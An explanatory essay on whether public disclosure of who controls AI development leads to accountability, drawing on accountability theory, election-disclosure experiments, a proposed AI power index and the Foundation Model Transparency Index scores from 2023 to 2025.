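# Public tracking of who holds power over AI as a means of democratic accountability

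## How public disclosure is supposed to lead to accountability

A small number of companies, investors and governments decide how to build advanced artificial intelligence, where to use it and which rules should apply to it. Public tracking of that power means regularly collecting and publishing who these people and organisations are and what they control. Sources include share prospectuses, lobbying and election filings, academic scorecards, satellite images of data centres and lists of the AI systems that government offices run. Supporters expect these records to help voters, legislatures, courts and journalists hold the powerful to account. Their expectation rests on a theory about how published facts change what powerful people do. The theory is much older than AI, and political scientists have tested parts of it in elections, with mixed results.

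Power over AI is the ability to change what others do about building, using or regulating it. The bases of this power are the resources that give someone that ability, such as money, data, legal authority and compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models). A person or company rarely holds all of them equally. A founder may own a tenth of a company but cast most of its votes. A chip maker that never trains a large model may still decide which developers can, and a minister with no stake in a company may be able to ban its product. A single figure such as a company's market value is therefore a poor measure of who has power over whom, and proposals like the AI Power Disparity Index try to measure several bases together.

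Transparency means that outsiders can find out what an actor holds or does. Many people use the word as a synonym for accountability, and Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), pulled the two apart. Accountability, in his definition, is a relationship between an actor and a forum, the forum being whatever body the actor answers to: a parliament, a court, an auditor, an electorate. He sets three conditions:

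- **Information.** The actor has an obligation to tell the forum about its conduct, and to explain and justify it.
- **Debate.** The forum can question the actor, including on whether the information is good enough.
- **Judgment with consequences.** The forum can approve or condemn the conduct, and the actor may face consequences.

The last condition deliberately requires only that consequences be possible. A minister whom parliament could dismiss is accountable to parliament even when it dismisses nobody. Bovens preferred "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman often has no power to punish but can still get people redress, and because having to explain oneself in front of television cameras is already a kind of consequence. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. An audit office can expose waste, which leads parliament to press the minister and the minister to press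 the agency. Most organisations that publish information about AI companies similarly depend on others to act, since they have no authority over the companies.

Under this definition, a company that posts a safety report on its website has been transparent but has not yet accounted to anyone. Bovens calls openness a prerequisite of accountability because forums need facts, but openness alone does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine them.

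Bovens had public bodies in mind, where accountability mainly follows the chain of delegation in reverse: civil servants answer to ministers, ministers to parliament, and members of parliament to voters. An AI company is outside that chain because voters delegated nothing to it. His definition of accountability still covers the company, since the forum that holds an actor to account does not have to be its employer; courts judge people who never worked for them. But the remaining forums are courts, regulators, professional bodies, and the looser scrutiny of interest groups and the general public. Bovens doubted that this looser scrutiny counted as full accountability, because such groups often cannot pass judgment or impose a penalty. He also described a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that an outsider struggles to establish who did what. With AI,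 this problem arises between companies as well as inside them. A chip maker, a cloud provider, the company that trained a model, another that adapted it and the hospital that bought it can each blame the others.

### The chain from publication to changed conduct

Bovens describes accountability as a static relationship, but people who campaign for disclosure are counting on a sequence of events: someone publishes a fact, someone else understands it, a forum with the means to act takes it up, and the powerful actor changes its conduct. This sequence breaks easily. Suppose that Halden, an invented company that makes AI models, gives $20 million to a campaign group fighting a state bill that would require outside safety tests.

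1. **Publication fails.** The group belongs to a class that need not name its donors, and the gift appears in no public record.
2. **Understanding fails.** The law does require the group to name donors, and the gift appears on page 640 of a filing, under the name of a subsidiary that no reporter connects with Halden.
3. **No forum can act.** A newspaper makes the connection. But the legislature has already voted the bill down, the gift was legal, and the voters who are angry with Halden cannot vote it out of office.
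4. **Conduct stays the same.** A committee summons Halden's chief executive and the state fines the company $50,000 for a late form. Halden pays, and gives $30 million the year after.

Selective disclosure, which means publishing what is favourable or harmless and withholding the rest, is a subtler problem than secrecy because every published statement may be true. In separate papers of 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that sellers will disclose even unfavourable information if nobody can lie undetected and buyers know what kind of information each seller has. The seller with the best product discloses its quality. Buyers then assume that the silent sellers are worse, so the next best discloses to escape that assumption, and so on down to the worst. The condition about buyers' knowledge is seldom met for AI companies. Outsiders seldom know what a company has measured, so they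 cannot tell a result it withheld from a test it never ran.

Asking every company the same questions every year makes missing answers stand out. Claims can also be verified by someone who does not depend on the company that made them. The 2025 California Report on Frontier AI Policy paired disclosure with outside checks.

An actor can also hide a fact by publishing too much. *Managing Opacity* (Stohl, Stohl and Leonardi, 2016) distinguishes accidental opacity, where the volume of material happens to bury what matters, from strategic opacity, where an organisation required to disclose information deliberately releases more than readers have time to examine. The classic example is a firm that answers a demand for records with hundreds of reams of printed paper. A rule against selective disclosure may encourage strategic opacity, and vice versa.

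Ananny and Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* questions the idea that being able to see a system means being able to govern it. It traces that idea through two and a half centuries of press laws, police science and freedom-of-information acts, and lists ten ways in which it fails. Several bear directly on power. Exposure relies on the people exposed being vulnerable to shame, and the data-broker industry has so far resisted every call to become more transparent. If corruption continues after it has been exposed, the public may become more cynical. Disclosure also leaves citizens to find, interpret and act on the information, and assumes they have the time and training to do so. Kemper and Kolkman's *Transparent to whom?* (2019) argues for a related condition, that algorithmic accountability requires a critical audience.

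Ananny and Crawford recommend looking across systems as well as inside them, at the people, firms and machines that a system connects. They wrote about algorithms, but their advice also suits the tracking of power. A record of who funds, supplies and owns an AI company shows such connections, and readers can follow it without access to the model's code. Their article is conceptual, and it shows ten ways disclosure can fail without estimating how often it does.

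In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared eighteen disclosure policies, most of them American, and found that many produced information that was incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to its intended users. In the successful policies, users factored the information into a decision they were going to make anyway, and the discloser could see their response and had a reason to react. Los Angeles County, for example, requires restaurants to post a hygiene grade at the entrance. Diners see the grade while deciding whether to go in, and an owner who notices customers staying away cleans the kitchen. The colour-coded terrorism alerts that the US government introduced in 2002 had no such effect, because they warned people of increased danger without giving them anything to do about it.

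Fung, Graham and Weil also explain why disclosure rules tend to weaken over time. The burden falls mostly on the organisations that must disclose, so they lobby against the rules, while each user gains only a little and seldom organises to defend them.

A restaurant's hygiene grade can be posted on its door, where customers see it as they decide whether to eat there. Facts about power over AI can't reach voters in the same way, because hardly any voter makes a weekly decision that depends on who controls the votes at an AI company or how many chips it has. The people who could use these facts routinely are mostly professionals, such as legislative staff, regulators, investors and reporters who cover AI. A report written for them may do more for accountability than one written for the general public, even if it is published for the public's benefit.

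Public reports can change conduct simply because someone might read them, even if few people act on them. School inspectors in the Netherlands and the UK put their reports on individual schools online so that parents could compare them. Bovens found little evidence that many parents acted on the detailed reports, yet head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. This effect probably depends on the actor believing that a reader could harm them. A head teacher competing for pupils has reason to believe this, but a company with few rivals may not.

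### Why people want it for AI

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues in *Artificial Power* (2025) that AI is fundamentally about the concentration of power in a few firms. Around 2012 it became clear that existing methods improved greatly when given more data and computing power. The companies that already had the data, machines, staff and access to customers moved fastest to exploit this. New challengers appeared with the ChatGPT boom, but two years later the institute counted much the same few companies: Microsoft, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, OpenAI with Microsoft's backing, and Anthropic with backing from Amazon and Google. It therefore wants people to ask whether the unaccountable power of the company that makes ChatGPT is good for society, rather than whether ChatGPT is useful. The institute wants to reject the industry's present course,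 and knowing who holds the power is only a first step towards that.

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the institute Forethought, notes in *Extreme power concentration* that large undertakings have always needed the cooperation of many people, who could refuse it. If AI comes to do most human work, she argues, a small group could act without persuading anyone, and everyone else would lose the leverage of being able to withhold their labour. She describes three ways a handful of people could then come to make the important decisions: they might seize existing institutions, grow so rich that institutions no longer matter, or benefit as the public becomes less able to understand events and organise a response.

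Transparency matters most on the last of these routes. Almost everybody would lose from extreme concentration, including most people who are powerful now. Hadshar expects them to try hard to prevent it if they can tell what is going on, but she doubts that they will be able to tell. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the careers-advice organisation that published her article, she said that by default it will be hard to find out who has the best models, who has the most compute and what deals the big actors are making with one another. Even people who know some of this may not be able to distinguish the usual collusion among business elites from a change that will permanently take away their own power.

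That last worry gives the best argument for regular reporting over occasional exposure. A single revelation about a deal or a donation looks like more of the same, but taking the same measurements each year would let readers see whether the largest developers' share of compute or their political spending is changing gradually or suddenly. Regular public reporting goes further than Hadshar's proposals. Her remedies include whistleblower protection and mandatory transparency about what AI systems can do, how their owners use them, and what safeguards and risk assessments exist. In the interview she asked that the right actors have the right information, which a confidential briefing to a legislature might achieve as well as a public index would.

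She acknowledges that the thinking is at an early stage, that the structural forces may be too strong to stop, and that giving governments more oversight of companies could help officials abuse their own positions. She also warns that very fast AI progress could leave election cycles too slow to have much influence, and an annual report would have the same problem. Her scenarios are speculative, but the case for tracking does not depend on them. If the AI Now Institute is even roughly right about the present, voters already have reason to want to know who makes decisions about AI.

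### The objection that visibility was never the problem

Scott Veitch, a legal theorist at the University of Hong Kong, thinks this approach rests on a mistake about what democracies do. In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), he points out that countries with free elections and a free press have lived for decades with great and growing inequalities of wealth. Newspapers print lists of billionaires, and it is well known that large corporations lawfully avoid much of their tax. If visibility were all that was missing, democracies would have dealt with these inequalities long ago.

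His explanation, which follows the economic historian Karl Polanyi, is that the American constitution gave private property the highest protection and so cut voters off from power over their economic life. On this view, a democratic state that leaves private economic power alone is working as designed. He calls the contrary belief the "democracy fallacy", and cites a warning from the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale that transparency rights might prove as empty as online consent boxes. He also cites Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, who notes that governments buy surveillance and security systems from the same companies they are supposed to oversee, and have their own reasons for keeping the details quiet.

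The objection applies to the step where a forum has to act. Much of what a tracker of AI power would publish is legal, such as shares that give a founder extra votes, a large political gift, or a contract for most of a supplier's chips. No court can punish a company for any of these, and Halden's gift would have gone unpunished however well informed the public was.

Veitch's claim that democracies cannot restrain economic power goes too far. A US federal judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, which the AI Now Institute counts as a landmark win. A year later the same judge declined to break the company up and ordered milder remedies, so the case also gives Veitch some support. Still, the outcome looks like partial restraint rather than impotence. Veitch replies to examples of legal reform that restraining economic power would mean discarding property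 and legal personality, but he offers little argument for this. Competition law, taxes and utility regulation all limit what owners may do without taking away their ownership.

Forums can also acquire powers they lack. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who counts building the capability to sanction as part of accountability, along with using it. Disclosure that persuades a legislature to write a new law has succeeded, even if nobody could act on the information when it was published. But the objection still holds in part, because publishing a fact about power is of little use unless some forum has authority over the matter or a realistic prospect of getting it.

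### What happened when voters got the facts

Elections are the easiest place to test whether disclosure leads to accountability, because it is clear who judges, when they do so and what the consequence is. The most encouraging evidence comes from Brazil. In 2003 the federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery, auditing their spending of federal money and publishing the findings. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), by Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan, treated the lottery as an experiment. Some towns got their audit reports before the municipal elections of October 2004 and others only afterwards. Because chance decided which, the two groups should have had equally corrupt mayors on average, but only voters in the first group could know the auditors' findings when they voted.

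Ferraz and Finan compared about 370 towns whose mayors could stand for re-election. On average, publishing the audits before the vote made little difference to re-election, but where the report listed two violations associated with corruption, it lowered the mayor's chance of re-election by about 7 percentage points. The drop was about 11 points in towns with a local radio station, where publication also improved the chances of mayors whose audits found no corruption. Radio stations were not assigned at random, so the towns that have them may differ in other ways, and this part of the result is less secure than the comparison based on the lottery. It still fits the theory closely, since the auditors published their findings, radio explained them to the public, and the election gave voters a chance to act on them.

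Ferraz and Finan returned to the audits in 2018 with Eric Avis and estimated that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8 per cent. They attributed most of that reduction to officials' fear of consequences other than losing votes, especially legal action.

*Information, Accountability, and Cumulative Learning* (2019), by Thad Dunning and colleagues, reports the results of a much larger effort, Metaketa I, a set of seven coordinated trials in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, India, Mexico and Uganda. Shortly before an election, the teams gave randomly selected voters information about their politicians' performance by leaflet, video or text message. They classed it as good or bad news according to whether it was better or worse than the voter had expected. They also registered their joint analysis before seeing the data, so that nobody could search for a striking result afterwards. On average,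 neither good nor bad news had a detectable effect on whether people voted for the incumbent.

Differences between countries alone do not explain the contrast. In the Brazilian trial, Taylor Boas, Daniel Hidalgo and Marcus Melo gave voters in the state of Pernambuco leaflets saying whether the audit court had rejected their mayor's accounts. Voters said in a survey that they would severely punish a hypothetical mayor whose accounts had been rejected, but the leaflets had no detectable effect on how people voted.

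Several things could reconcile the two findings, most obviously the channel. A radio report reaches a whole town at once, whereas a leaflet reaches one household and competes with everything else that arrives in the last weeks before a vote. Radio listeners also know that their neighbours have heard the report, and the mayor's opponents can campaign on it. The content may also matter, since the 2003 auditors reported specific abuses in an official document, while some of the Metaketa teams described ordinary performance that may not have surprised voters much. Averaging good and bad news together explains part of the gap, since the Brazilian audits also had little effect across all towns combined. It can't explain all of it, because the Metaketa teams separated good news from bad and still found no effect.

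Ferraz and Finan's result also comes from a single study of a few hundred towns, in a field where journals have tended to favor positive findings. The preregistered trials deserve more weight in judging how a typical information campaign affects votes. The Brazilian audits are better evidence of the effect official findings can have once mass media report them.

Neither result transfers directly to AI companies, because voters can remove a mayor but not a chief executive. A citizen who dislikes what she learns about an AI company can only vote for a legislator, who may not care about the subject, who has positions on many other issues, and who would have to persuade colleagues to pass a law. That adds at least two steps between disclosure and accountability, and the Metaketa trials suggest that disclosure can have little effect even with fewer steps. People also agree that a mayor should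 not steal, but they disagree about whether a founder should control a company's votes, so publishing who controls them does not settle whether anything is wrong. Investors and large customers can hurt a company more directly than voters can, though they may like the concentration of power that worries other people.

### Four questions for any disclosure

The Brazilian audits do illustrate what must be in place for disclosure to lead to accountability. One can ask four questions to look for the same conditions wherever someone publishes facts about power over AI.

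- **Who holds the information?** In Brazil the town hall did, in its ledgers and its half-finished buildings. For AI it may be a company, a supplier, a government customer or, as with a data centre visible from orbit, anyone who looks.
- **Who can compel its release?** The federal government had legal authority to inspect the books, and the lottery kept mayors from choosing when. An actor that discloses only what it likes, when it likes, has every opportunity for selective disclosure.
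- **Who can check it?** The auditors visited the towns and did not work for the mayors. Without a check of this kind a reader must either trust the discloser or ignore it.
- **Who can act on it?** Voters could remove a mayor and prosecutors could charge one. An AI company has no voters to face, so the answer has to name a particular court, regulator, legislature or group of shareholders, along with the power it would use.

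## A proposal to measure power over AI

People who track power over AI rely mostly on records made for other purposes, such as informing investors or complying with lobbying law. *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes an index designed to track that power. It would show which actors can influence which others over AI, and how that changes over time. The paper provides a framework but no measured values.

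The proposal starts from the political scientist Robert Dahl, who wrote in 1957 that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Power in this sense is a relation between two actors, so a cloud company may have great power over a start-up that rents its servers and none over a foreign government. Kim and colleagues therefore call it futile to look for a single number for an actor's total power.

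They take the wording of their definition from a later textbook by Dahl and Bruce Stinebrickner, which adds that B must move in a direction A wants. An index that followed this definition strictly would leave out two harms they discuss. One of their examples of the technology sector's power is a model whose users go on to harm themselves or others, but presumably no company wants that harm. They also worry about automation hurting low-paid workers, which may be a side effect that nobody sought.

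### The six parts of the vector

Kim and colleagues describe A's power over B with a list of six entries, which they call a vector. The first four come from Dahl's 1957 paper.

- Bases are A's resources, which have no effect until A uses them.
- Means are the ways A uses its bases to influence B. A government passes a law, for instance, or a company funds a laboratory.
- Scope is the range of B's behaviour that A can affect. A social media company may be able to change a user's political beliefs and her mood.
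- Degree is how far A changes the probability of each action within the scope. If a regulator's warning raises the chance that a developer delays a product from 10 to 70 per cent, the degree for that action is 60 percentage points.
- Cost to A is what A spends or risks by exerting the influence.
- Cost to B is what B loses by complying.

Dahl also wrote about domain, the number of others A has power over. The vector omits it because anyone can calculate it by counting the pairs in which A appears.

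Kim and colleagues define the cost to B inconsistently. In their text it is the cost of complying, but in the caption of their diagram it is the cost of refusing. An index needs both figures, because they have opposite effects on whether B obeys. If a demand costs B $1 million to obey and $50 million to refuse, B will probably obey, and if the sums are reversed it probably won't.

### Microsoft's power over OpenAI

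Filling in the vector for Microsoft and OpenAI shows how much of it the public could know. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI since 2019 and supplies much of its computing. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered five companies to answer questions about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. FTC staff published what they learned in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) provides a public dataset for more recent terms. It used a language model to extract ties between AI organisations from over 13,000 news articles, press releases and other public documents.

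| Entry | Microsoft's power over OpenAI | Could public data supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | $13.75 billion invested by late 2024; data centres; access to OpenAI's technology until 2032 | Mostly, from company filings and the press |
| Means | Contract rights; OpenAI's promise to buy a further $250 billion of cloud services | Partly: the companies announce large sums but not all the terms |
| Scope | Where OpenAI runs its models, who may sell them, how it spends its money | Partly, from announced deals |
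| Degree | How much more likely OpenAI is to choose Microsoft's cloud because of Microsoft's influence | No |
| Cost to A | Any discounts on computing; damage to Microsoft's own investment if OpenAI suffers | Partly: the investment is public, the discounts mostly not |
| Cost to B | If it complies, better offers forgone; if it refuses, breach of contract and the work of moving to another cloud | No: the kinds of cost are public, the sums are not |

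The size of the investments was public before the FTC's inquiry. FTC staff wanted the terms that press releases had left out. They found that the cloud companies had, to varying degrees, rights to be consulted, to exercise some control and to receive exclusive treatment, and that the developers had to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud. But the staff aggregated or anonymised confidential terms to protect trade secrets, so despite a compulsory inquiry, the public still cannot fill in every entry even for Microsoft.

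Degree would be hard to estimate even with access to every contract, because it compares what OpenAI did with what it would have done otherwise. One could compare OpenAI's behaviour before and after the partnership stopped being exclusive, but the company also grew much larger in the meantime, which could also explain any change. A second vector would have to describe OpenAI's power over Microsoft, which has built OpenAI's models into its products.

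Bases are the easiest entry to fill in, and the hardest are the entries that show whether those bases matter. Unlike the FTC, a team of academics can't compel anyone to answer, so an index built from public data would tend to count money and chips. Kim and colleagues list this reduction of power to resources among the common mistakes in measuring power.

### Choosing the actors and the indicators

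The framework starts with four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. Each has some power over the others. Universities train the researchers whom companies hire, while companies fund research and control access to the best models. Governments make laws and buy AI systems, and campaign groups audit those systems and sue over them. Kim and colleagues believe the technology sector is gaining power over the rest, but they infer this from general trends, such as rising private investment, and have not measured it.

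Groups this broad would hide Microsoft's power over OpenAI, since both companies belong to the technology sector. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that no group is uniform and suggest that a finished index might divide that sector into ten actors. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) instead divides actors into the state, enterprises, people and AI itself, although Dahl's definition covers only human actors.

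Kim and colleagues plan three outputs: a profile of each actor's power over all the others, a set of numbers for each pair, and a written report on the nuances behind the numbers. This would be a lot of work, because ten technology actors and the three other groups make 13 actors, with 156 one-way relations between them. At six entries per relation, that is 936 entries, and scope and degree then need a separate figure for every action they cover. They would like an established project, such as Stanford University's annual AI Index, to host the work.

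The paper leaves the choice of indicators to a panel of experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer questions anonymously over several rounds. The organisers would recruit from all four groups, starting with people they know, asking them for more names, and then adding members from any underrepresented group. In the first round, the organisers would ask broadly what the index should capture. In later rounds, the experts would decide which actors to include, which indicators and data to use, how to handle missing data, and who should publish the results. After each round, the organisers would report the ideas raised and the support for each, and the experts could revise their answers. The process would end once the answers stopped changing.

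Anonymity is meant to stop panellists from deferring to one another. In an open meeting, a campaigner might keep quiet in front of a well-known professor or a company's chief scientist, and Kim and colleagues think this is especially likely when the subject is power. But anonymity doesn't stop panellists from arguing in their own interest, and may make it harder to notice when they do. An employee of a cloud company could argue against counting cloud contracts, and the other panellists wouldn't know to discount the argument because they couldn't see who made it.

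Kim and colleagues rely on balanced recruitment to deal with bias in the panel. This works when the groups' interests offset one another, but less well when they coincide. Companies and their government customers, for example, may both prefer to keep their contracts confidential.

A panel could also publish its disagreements. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) ran a two-round Delphi study on AI governance with European policymakers, researchers and NGOs, and used it to examine the tensions between experts. If the organisers of a power index published how each group voted on each indicator, readers could see whether companies opposed the indicators that made them look powerful.

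Nobody seems to have published results from such a panel or scores for the index. The closest existing work measures other things. The AI Pluralism Index, introduced in *Measuring What Matters* (2025), assesses whether the people AI affects can influence the companies that provide it. The dataset by Cen and colleagues records ties between pairs of organisations, as the power index would, but it only counts them and doesn't estimate how far one organisation can change another's behaviour.

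### What a concentration index misses

Kim and colleagues hope that governments will use their index much as US competition authorities use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a measure of how far a few firms dominate a market. To calculate it, one squares each firm's percentage share and adds up the results. For an invented cloud market with four firms, whose shares are 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

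A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is about 3.3 here. US agencies treat a market as highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800, as this one does.

Now suppose the largest firm quietly acquires most of the votes in the second largest, and both keep their names and customers. Counting them separately still gives 3,000, but counting them as one firm gives 70² + 20² + 10² = 5,400. Or suppose the smallest firm owns the only factory that makes the chips the other three need. It could bring all three to a halt, but the score would still be 3,000. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) concludes that the index is simple and useful but does not capture an actor's position in a network or its coalitions. The index also leaves out anything that happens outside the market, such as lobbying.

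A high score doesn't prove that firms have power even within their market, because efficient firms may have won more customers. Still, a common scale allows comparisons that separate reports would not. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for each layer of the industry and got about 1,150 for the use of frontier models and 1,410 for cloud computing, compared with 8,100 for the advanced packaging of AI chips and 10,000 for the machines that print the most advanced chips. If these figures are right, much of the public debate about competition in AI concerns the industry's least concentrated layer.

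The result depends heavily on what one counts, though. Cen and colleagues applied the same formula to each company's share of documented business ties, and their results convert to about 360 for AI models and 540 for computing hardware. Like Akimitsu, they found hardware more concentrated than models, but the two sets of figures differ so much that they don't seem to describe the same industry. Cen and colleagues expect that shares of revenue would have given higher figures.

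### How the weights decide the ranking

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is calculated from market shares alone, but an index of power would be a composite index, so somebody would have to choose weights for measurements as different as money and legal authority.

Suppose experts score two invented actors out of 100. Halden, the AI company from the earlier example, has a lot of money and computing but few ways to use them on others, so it gets 80 for bases and 40 for means. Pellworth, an investment fund, is poorer, but its partners sit on company boards and standards committees, so it gets 50 for bases and 75 for means.

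| Weights | Halden | Pellworth |
|---|---|---|
| 70% bases, 30% means | 68 | 57.5 |
| 40% bases, 60% means | 56 | 65 |

Halden ranks first if bases carry more than about 54 per cent of the weight, and Pellworth ranks first below that. Further research on the two actors would not settle which weights to use, because there is no standard way to convert chips into board seats. Equal weights also favour one actor, putting Pellworth ahead by 62.5 to 60.

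Real rankings can change just as easily. Cen and colleagues ranked organisations by several standard measures of importance in a network. Google came first by number of ties. OpenAI came first on PageRank, which gives more weight to links from well-connected organisations, and the chip designer NVIDIA came first by the number of organisations within two steps downstream of it. When they ranked organisations by how far upstream they are as suppliers, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC came first, although it was not in the top 15 by number of ties. US federal agencies ranked near the bottom because they mostly buy AI. The US government can also order companies to hand over their contracts, as the FTC did, but a ranking of suppliers does not measure that power.

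The dataset is biased because the researchers began their searches from 36 model developers and public documents leave out private deals. But this bias can't explain why the leader changes, because the first three rankings all use the same data.

Kim and colleagues anticipated the problem. They accept that the parts of the vector may have no common unit, and their framework lets readers compare actors one entry at a time. They also intend to follow a handbook on composite indices from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The handbook includes a step for testing how sensitive the results are to such choices. This answers the objection for anyone who reads the separate entries, but it fits less well with the rest of their case, where they praise indices for condensing complicated ideas into a single, easily understood measure. They also say the goal is not to reduce the index to zero,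 which makes sense only if the index is a number.

### Would an index help?

Their main precedents are V-Dem, a project that rates how democratic countries are, and the Human Development Index, which combines income with health and education. They credit the Human Development Index with widening economic policy beyond growth and income, and hope to shift discussion of AI from what the technology can do towards who controls it. The index's history suggests that the weighting problem need not defeat the proposal. The index gives its three components equal weight by convention, and readers who dislike that can look at the components separately. But governments already record the life expectancy, schooling and income data it uses, whereas nobody keeps comparable statistics on power over AI, such as what Microsoft could make OpenAI do.

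V-Dem is a closer match because it uses experts to judge aspects of politics that no official statistic captures. Experts might help assess the kind of power that is hardest to observe. Political scientists after Dahl pointed out that the powerful often win by keeping a question off the agenda or by shaping what people want. If Halden persuades a legislator not to draft a bill, there is no vote to record and perhaps no document.

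Kim and colleagues say their framework could be extended to cover this, and suggest indicators such as the number of press releases an actor issues. They concede that this is an imperfect proxy but think it would still be useful. Press releases seem a particularly bad choice because the measure would be systematically biased. A company that loses in private and then complains in public would score higher than one that gets its way with a phone call. Asking legislative staff whose objections they expect before they start drafting would probably be more informative, though it would depend on their candour.

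The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index gets much of its influence from the agencies that use it, which can challenge mergers and have published the thresholds at which a merger raises concern. The power index has no threshold, and Kim and colleagues deliberately propose no ideal balance because they think some inequalities are desirable, such as a government's greater power to regulate. They expect policymakers, companies, researchers and campaigners to use the index, but they don't make any particular body responsible for responding to it. In Bovens's terms, it would provide information but no forum that can question the actor or impose consequences. Their example of a law that corrected an imbalance of power is the European Union's data protection regulation of 2016, which legislators passed without any such index.

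The vector may be more useful to a regulator than to the public. A competition authority examining a partnership could ask both companies for the missing entries and check their answers against the contracts. It would not need to add the entries up. The FTC's staff nearly did this in 2024, although they stressed that their study was not a formal legal or economic analysis and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

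## Scoring AI companies on transparency year by year

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they tell the public about their main foundation model, a large model that people can adapt to many tasks, like those behind ChatGPT. University researchers have scored companies this way three times, in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025, in a project run by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). Nobody has yet scored AI companies on their power. At the end of July 2026, the project's results page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), still showed the December 2025 edition as the newest.

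The scores measure only disclosure, so a company that publishes the low wages it pays its data workers scores higher than one that pays well but doesn't disclose its rates.

### How a question becomes a score

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) divided transparency into 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators. Some concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and compute. Others concern the model itself, including its abilities and risks, and the rest concern how the company distributes it and how people use it. Each indicator is worth one point and has a definition and notes on what a sufficient answer contains. Weighting them equally brings back the problem with composite indices. In the 2025 edition, naming the program that collects web pages for training and saying how site owners can opt out counts for as much as revealing what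 the model cost to build.

For example, a company earns the "compute provider" point if it says whose computers trained its model. The researchers accept only an explicit statement, even if the company thinks the answer is obvious, so that others can repeat the scoring. Two researchers score each company separately and then compare their marks. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4 per cent of 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 through discussion. The researchers then send the company its provisional marks with reasons, and it can dispute them, point to documents the researchers missed or publish something new.

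Nine of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition earned this point, but OpenAI did not. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI answered "Microsoft Azure" in 2024 but gave no answer a year later. Microsoft is no longer OpenAI's exclusive supplier, so an outsider can't be sure whose machines trained o3, the model OpenAI put forward.

All ten companies used their right to reply in 2023, and eight contested some of their marks. In 2025 the average company clarified, corrected or added to its answers on about 19 indicators, which raised its score by nearly 10 points.

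The researchers have collected answers differently for each edition. In 2023 they searched public documents themselves. In 2024 they asked 19 companies to write reports covering all 100 indicators, and 14 agreed. For 2025 they approached 23 companies but only seven wrote reports, so the researchers wrote reports on six others, including Anthropic, that they thought too important to leave out. An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 helped them search. It found extra material on an average of 13 indicators per company and missed material on eight, and people still had to check what it found.

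The indicators stayed the same for the first two editions. In 2025 the researchers kept nine, reworked 36 and wrote 55 new ones. They also made some indicators harder to meet. For example, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of several things its model could do, even one as vague as "text generation", but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

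### Scores from 2023 to 2025

The table covers the nine companies that the researchers scored in both 2024 and 2025. The last three rows are averages.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
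| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| All companies in that edition | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| The six companies in every edition | 36 | 54 | 43 |
| The nine companies above | – | 55 | 49 |

The joint developers of StarCoder, a code-writing model, received the highest mark in 2024 (85) but did not appear in 2025. Four companies first appeared in 2025, all with low marks: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14).

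The rise in 2024 came largely from the new method. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that companies used their reports to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which added about 14 points to the average score. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, went from 25 to 75 with the same model, Jurassic-2, by answering questions it had previously left open.

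The average score fell 17 points in 2025, which the researchers describe as a year of decline, but much of that fall comes from a change in which companies they scored. The five that left after 2024 had averaged about 63, while the four that joined averaged about 22. Among the nine companies that stayed, the average fell by only six points, and some of that may reflect the harder indicators. Two of the nine, Anthropic and Mistral, also stopped writing their own reports, which tends to lower a score because the researchers can't find information that a company hasn't published.

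Seven of the nine companies still lost points, and several stopped publishing facts they had published a year earlier. Those withdrawals are better evidence of growing secrecy than the average score, because they don't depend on which companies were chosen or how the indicators were worded. It is hard to say how much less open the industry as a whole became between 2024 and 2025.

### Missing documents and withdrawn facts

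In 2023 Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second among the six companies that appear in every edition. By 2025 Meta was last and OpenAI second to last.

Missing documentation is part of the explanation. Developers usually release a new model with a model card, a short account of its uses, tests and limits, and often a longer technical report on how they built it. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its main model in 2025. The report on the earlier Llama 2 had listed the kinds of harmful answer Meta wanted the model to avoid, but Meta published no such list for Llama 4. In 2024 Meta said it had used 16,000 chips, but in 2025 it gave only the type of chip and the total hours. Meta wrote its own report for the 2025 index and could have filled these gaps there, so the missing technical report can't be the whole explanation.

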